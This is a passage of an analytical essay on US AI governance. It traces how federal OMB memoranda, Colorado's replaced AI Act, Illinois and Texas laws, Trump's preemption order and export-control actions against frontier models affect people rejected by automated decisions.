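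OMB also reset the deadline, giving agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the new minimum practices in place, so for a year after the old duties ended, the new ones were not yet due. Gaikwad and colleagues' November 2026 account of federal policy ends with this memorandum.

### One benefit decision at three dates

Suppose a federal agency uses machine learning to score applications for a disability benefit and rejects someone mainly because of the score. The system is in full use, and the agency has no waiver or extension. The table shows what the applicant could expect under the Blueprint and under each memorandum.

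| | October 2022 | December 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out that AI was involved | OSTP recommends notice | The agency must notify the applicant | The agency must list the system in a public inventory, but need not notify the applicant |
| Review by a person | OSTP recommends it | The agency must offer it where practicable | The agency must offer it "when appropriate" |
| Opting out of the AI | OSTP recommends it "where appropriate" | The agency must offer it where practicable | The agency need not offer it |
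| Testing before use | OSTP recommends it | The agency must test the system | The agency must test the system |
| Power to enforce any of this in court | None | None | None |

In 2022 the applicant would have had to rely on the ordinary law of the benefit programme. That law would usually have provided for a written refusal and an appeal, but the refusal might not have mentioned any software.

By December 2024 the letter should have disclosed the AI and explained how to contact the agency and appeal. If it didn't, the applicant could complain, but OMB had said in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The 2025 memorandum has the same footnote.

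Today the applicant can probably still appeal, but has less chance of doing so effectively. Someone who does not know about the score will naturally argue about medical records, when the problem may be that the system misread them or learned from unrepresentative cases. The applicant could look through the agency's inventory and guess which system was responsible, but the inventory does not show which decisions each system influenced.

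### Do agencies do what they are told?

All of this assumes that agencies comply. Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of public records by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, which could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. The requirements came from two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020, all of which were binding. The true rate could be higher, since an agency may act without publishing evidence of it, but making the requirements binding did not ensure that the public could verify compliance.

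Agencies reported a better record on Biden's order. In July 2024 they said they had completed every task due by then on time, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). But this was the government's account of its own work, and it came four months before the minimum practices were due, so it is not evidence that any rejected applicant received a notice.

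### Continuity and equity

Hine and Floridi wrote about federal policy again in 2025, after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan that July. They stressed both the continuity between administrations and the removal of equity aims. For example, the plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST framework, the other source of the 2024 practices.

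The two memoranda fit this reading. Chief AI officers, inventories, impact assessments and most of the list of sensitive uses, including face recognition by federal police, remained in place after the change of president. But in 2024 OMB had told agencies to measure whether a system worked worse for some demographic groups, and to reduce disparities that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. In 2025 it asked them to record any data on legally protected groups, plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for violations of civil rights law, all of which an agency could do without comparing error rates between groups.

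OMB also removed the duty to consult affected communities, "including underserved communities", and replaced it with an option for users and the public to submit feedback where appropriate. In 2023, Hine and Floridi had been most impressed by the Blueprint's attention to communities. OMB had partly answered their complaint about the environment in 2024 by advising agencies to consider carbon emissions and data centres' use of resources when buying large AI services, but it dropped the advice the following year.

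## Did anything bind private companies? Congress, the states and the White House

There seems to be no count of the companies that adopted the Blueprint's practices. Hine and Floridi thought it would take new legislation to oblige companies to comply.

### Congress

The privacy bill had come closer to passing than the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the other federal bill they named. A House committee approved the privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in committee in 2024. Sponsors reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2023 and 2025. Congress had enacted neither bill by December 2026.

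Hine (2024), in *Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen*, was too optimistic about Congress in judging that the United States was "slowly moving towards concrete legislation" after years of industry self-regulation. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without the subject's consent. But the law covers only that kind of content and does not help people denied a job or loan by an automated system.

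In 2025 Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Congress later declined to pass a similar ban through the annual defence bill, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. All 50 states introduced AI bills that year and 38 adopted some, so Hine's description fits the states much better.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

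Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was probably the nearest any state came to enacting the Blueprint. It covered "high-risk" AI in employment, education, lending, housing, healthcare, insurance, and legal and government services. Developers and the companies using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or could have foreseen. Companies using the systems would also have had to:

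- assess them regularly and keep a policy for managing their risks
- tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them
- give reasons for adverse decisions
- let people correct their data and appeal

The state attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but wanted legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Business groups complained that it was vague and burdensome. According to Axios, more than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape it. Unlike the Blueprint, the act carried penalties, which gave them a reason to spend money on lobbying. IBM and Microsoft generally supported the act but asked for narrower wording.

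In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its 2024 act to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, arguing that the act violated its right to free speech, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the act by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), so the 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

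The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is much narrower. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that it also drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly for notice, explanation, correction of data and human review.

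The new law's definition of what it covers is closer to the Blueprint's. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the technology must process personal data and produce an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that helps someone decide about an individual. The output must also be more than a trivial factor and affect the result. The technology does not have to use machine learning, so a scoring formula whose weights an official chose by hand could count, although OMB's 2024 memorandum would have excluded it. The law exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

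Laws on AI discrimination took effect in Illinois and Texas in January 2026. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the effect is discriminatory, even if nobody intended it. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, an example OSTP itself had given, and requires them to disclose that they are using AI. Texas forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intention of discriminating unlawfully. This standard is much easier to meet, because most of the failures OSTP described were unintentional, such as the hiring tool that learned from a mostly male workforce.

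| Law | In force | Blueprint principles it enacts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Never | Algorithmic discrimination protections; notice and explanation; human alternatives; some of the testing under safe and effective systems | Attorney general |
| Colorado, 2026 | From January 2027 | Notice and explanation; human review, but no opt-out | Attorney general |
| Illinois, on AI in employment | Since January 2026 | Algorithmic discrimination protections; notice | The state human rights agency; affected people, who can go to court after filing a charge |
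| Texas | Since January 2026 | Algorithmic discrimination protections, against intentional discrimination only | Attorney general |

Illinois is again the state that gives the affected person most power, as it was with its biometric privacy act.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a warehouse company in Denver uses software to rank job applicants. In February 2027, the company rejects someone because the software ranked them low after it mistakenly found a gap in their employment history.

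The company must have given notice before using the software, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the software's name and developer and what kinds of personal data went into it. The applicant can then have the employment dates corrected. The law does not require the company to correct the score, so the applicant also needs to ask for human review.

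The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and "not default to the system output". This is close to what OSTP wanted for the patient whose doctors were afraid to override the software. But the company only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with 20,000 applicants for 50 jobs might argue that reviewing every rejection would not meet that standard. The applicant also has no right to avoid the software. A separate Colorado privacy law lets consumers opt out of some automated profiling, but it does not protect them as job applicants.

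If the company ignores all this, the applicant can complain to the attorney general, who must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem before taking action. The new law expressly bars the applicant from suing under it.

In a state with no such law, the company can send a one-line rejection that does not mention the software. The applicant will probably never learn about the mistaken gap, and the error may not break any law. Federal law still forbids discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, however the employer makes the decision. But the applicant would need some reason to suspect discrimination, and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects rather than intent.

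Private parties can still sue under the old statutes, and their lawsuits may even reach software vendors, which Engler thought the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could not reach. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. In 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. That ruling was preliminary, and the court had not decided whether the software discriminated.

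### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI. Ropes & Gray describe several instructions in it to federal officials:

- *Lawsuits.* The Attorney General must create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, for example as unconstitutional restrictions on interstate commerce.
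- *A review of state laws.* The Commerce Secretary must publish an evaluation of "onerous" ones, particularly any that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs". The evaluation could give the task force a list of targets, but it does not change the laws on the list.
- *Money.* The Commerce Secretary must set out when states with restrictive AI laws may lose certain funds from the federal broadband programme. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants.
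- *Federal standards.* The Federal Communications Commission must consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal law against deceptive business practices preempts state laws on AI outputs.
- *A bill.* Two White House advisers must draft legislation to preempt state AI laws broadly, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchasing.

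None of this overrides a state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause lets federal law override conflicting state law, but an executive order is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress has authorised. Even when there is a real conflict, someone has to raise it in a lawsuit, and companies must keep obeying the state law until a court strikes it down. The government would also have to identify a federal law that the state law obstructs, which will be difficult because Trump acknowledged in the order that no national standard exists yet.

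The order therefore depends on Congress or the courts, as the Blueprint did. It is still stronger than the Blueprint because federal officials have to carry it out, and a state that needs broadband money might give up a law that would have survived in court.

The administration's main argument is that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states are in effect regulating businesses beyond their borders. The argument has some merit, since an employer who hires in ten states would rather write one notice than ten. But Ropes & Gray expect states to answer that the Supreme Court does not treat a law as invalid merely because it has effects elsewhere. Most state AI laws also treat local and outside developers alike, and a company may be able to offer a different version of its model in each state. The number 50 is an exaggeration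 for now, since most states have passed narrow laws on particular sectors. If the courts struck down the state laws before Congress passed a standard, the rejected applicant in Denver would be in the same position as one in a state with no law.

Trump also singled out Colorado's 2024 act, saying it might force models to "produce false results" to avoid differences between groups. That would be a serious objection if the act had made software misstate facts, but an applicant's score is a prediction, and marking down résumés that contain the word "women's" is unlikely to make it more accurate. The objection matters less now that Colorado has dropped the duty. Trump's order may have added to the pressure on the state, but Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the act.

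The xAI lawsuit could still delay the replacement. The court ordered the attorney general not to enforce either version until 14 days after it rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in May that the company intended to file a new request. Meanwhile, the attorney general proposed detailed rules on 11 August and took comments until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

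The White House published its recommendations for legislation in March 2026, and members of Congress have since written their own drafts. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the preemption would apply to laws on AI development. Colorado and Illinois mostly regulate employers and others who use AI, so their laws might largely survive.

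A Senate draft from September would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Whether the bill would leave a rejected applicant better off depends on whether the duty of care covers unfair decisions or only dangerous models.

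Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and two co-authors (2026) think Democratic control could bring a federal standard, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork.

### Binding AI companies without a new law

Two presidents have nevertheless imposed duties on AI companies without new legislation from Congress. In Executive Order 14110, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of very large models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about the model's training, how they protected its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it performed in safety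 tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

Trump went much further in June 2026. On 2 June he signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share their most capable models with the government before release. He said he did not intend to create a licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

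The department used export control law, which normally governs what companies may send abroad. Under that law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, effective immediately and without the public comment that an ordinary rule needs. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

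Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. People who use a model over the internet send prompts and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights or source code. The department has not traditionally counted that sort of cloud service as an export. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might train a rival model on enough of the answers. But its rules do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner inside the country as a release of controlled technology, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

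The two sides also disagreed on the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got round Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could find.

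The government let the models return on 1 July. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited for approval before a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that it was still unclear which models it covered. (Conner wrote both pieces, so they are not independent support for the same view.)

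These cases disprove any general claim that the government needs new legislation to control AI companies. They are weaker evidence against Hine and Floridi's forecast, which was about the Blueprint. The reporting duty and the export controls overlap with one of the Blueprint's principles, *safe and effective systems*, because OSTP wanted developers to test systems before release and be willing to withhold them. But officials were worried about cyberattacks and other threats to national security. The reports Biden required went to the government, not the public. Neither action required a company to look for discrimination, ask for consent to use personal data, explain a decision or provide a human reviewer.

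Both presidents also relied on statutes that Congress had already passed. The Commerce Department could cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, even if the department stretched it. No comparable federal statute gives job applicants a general right to know that software caused their rejection, so a president who wanted to make every private employer tell them would have to ask Congress for a law.
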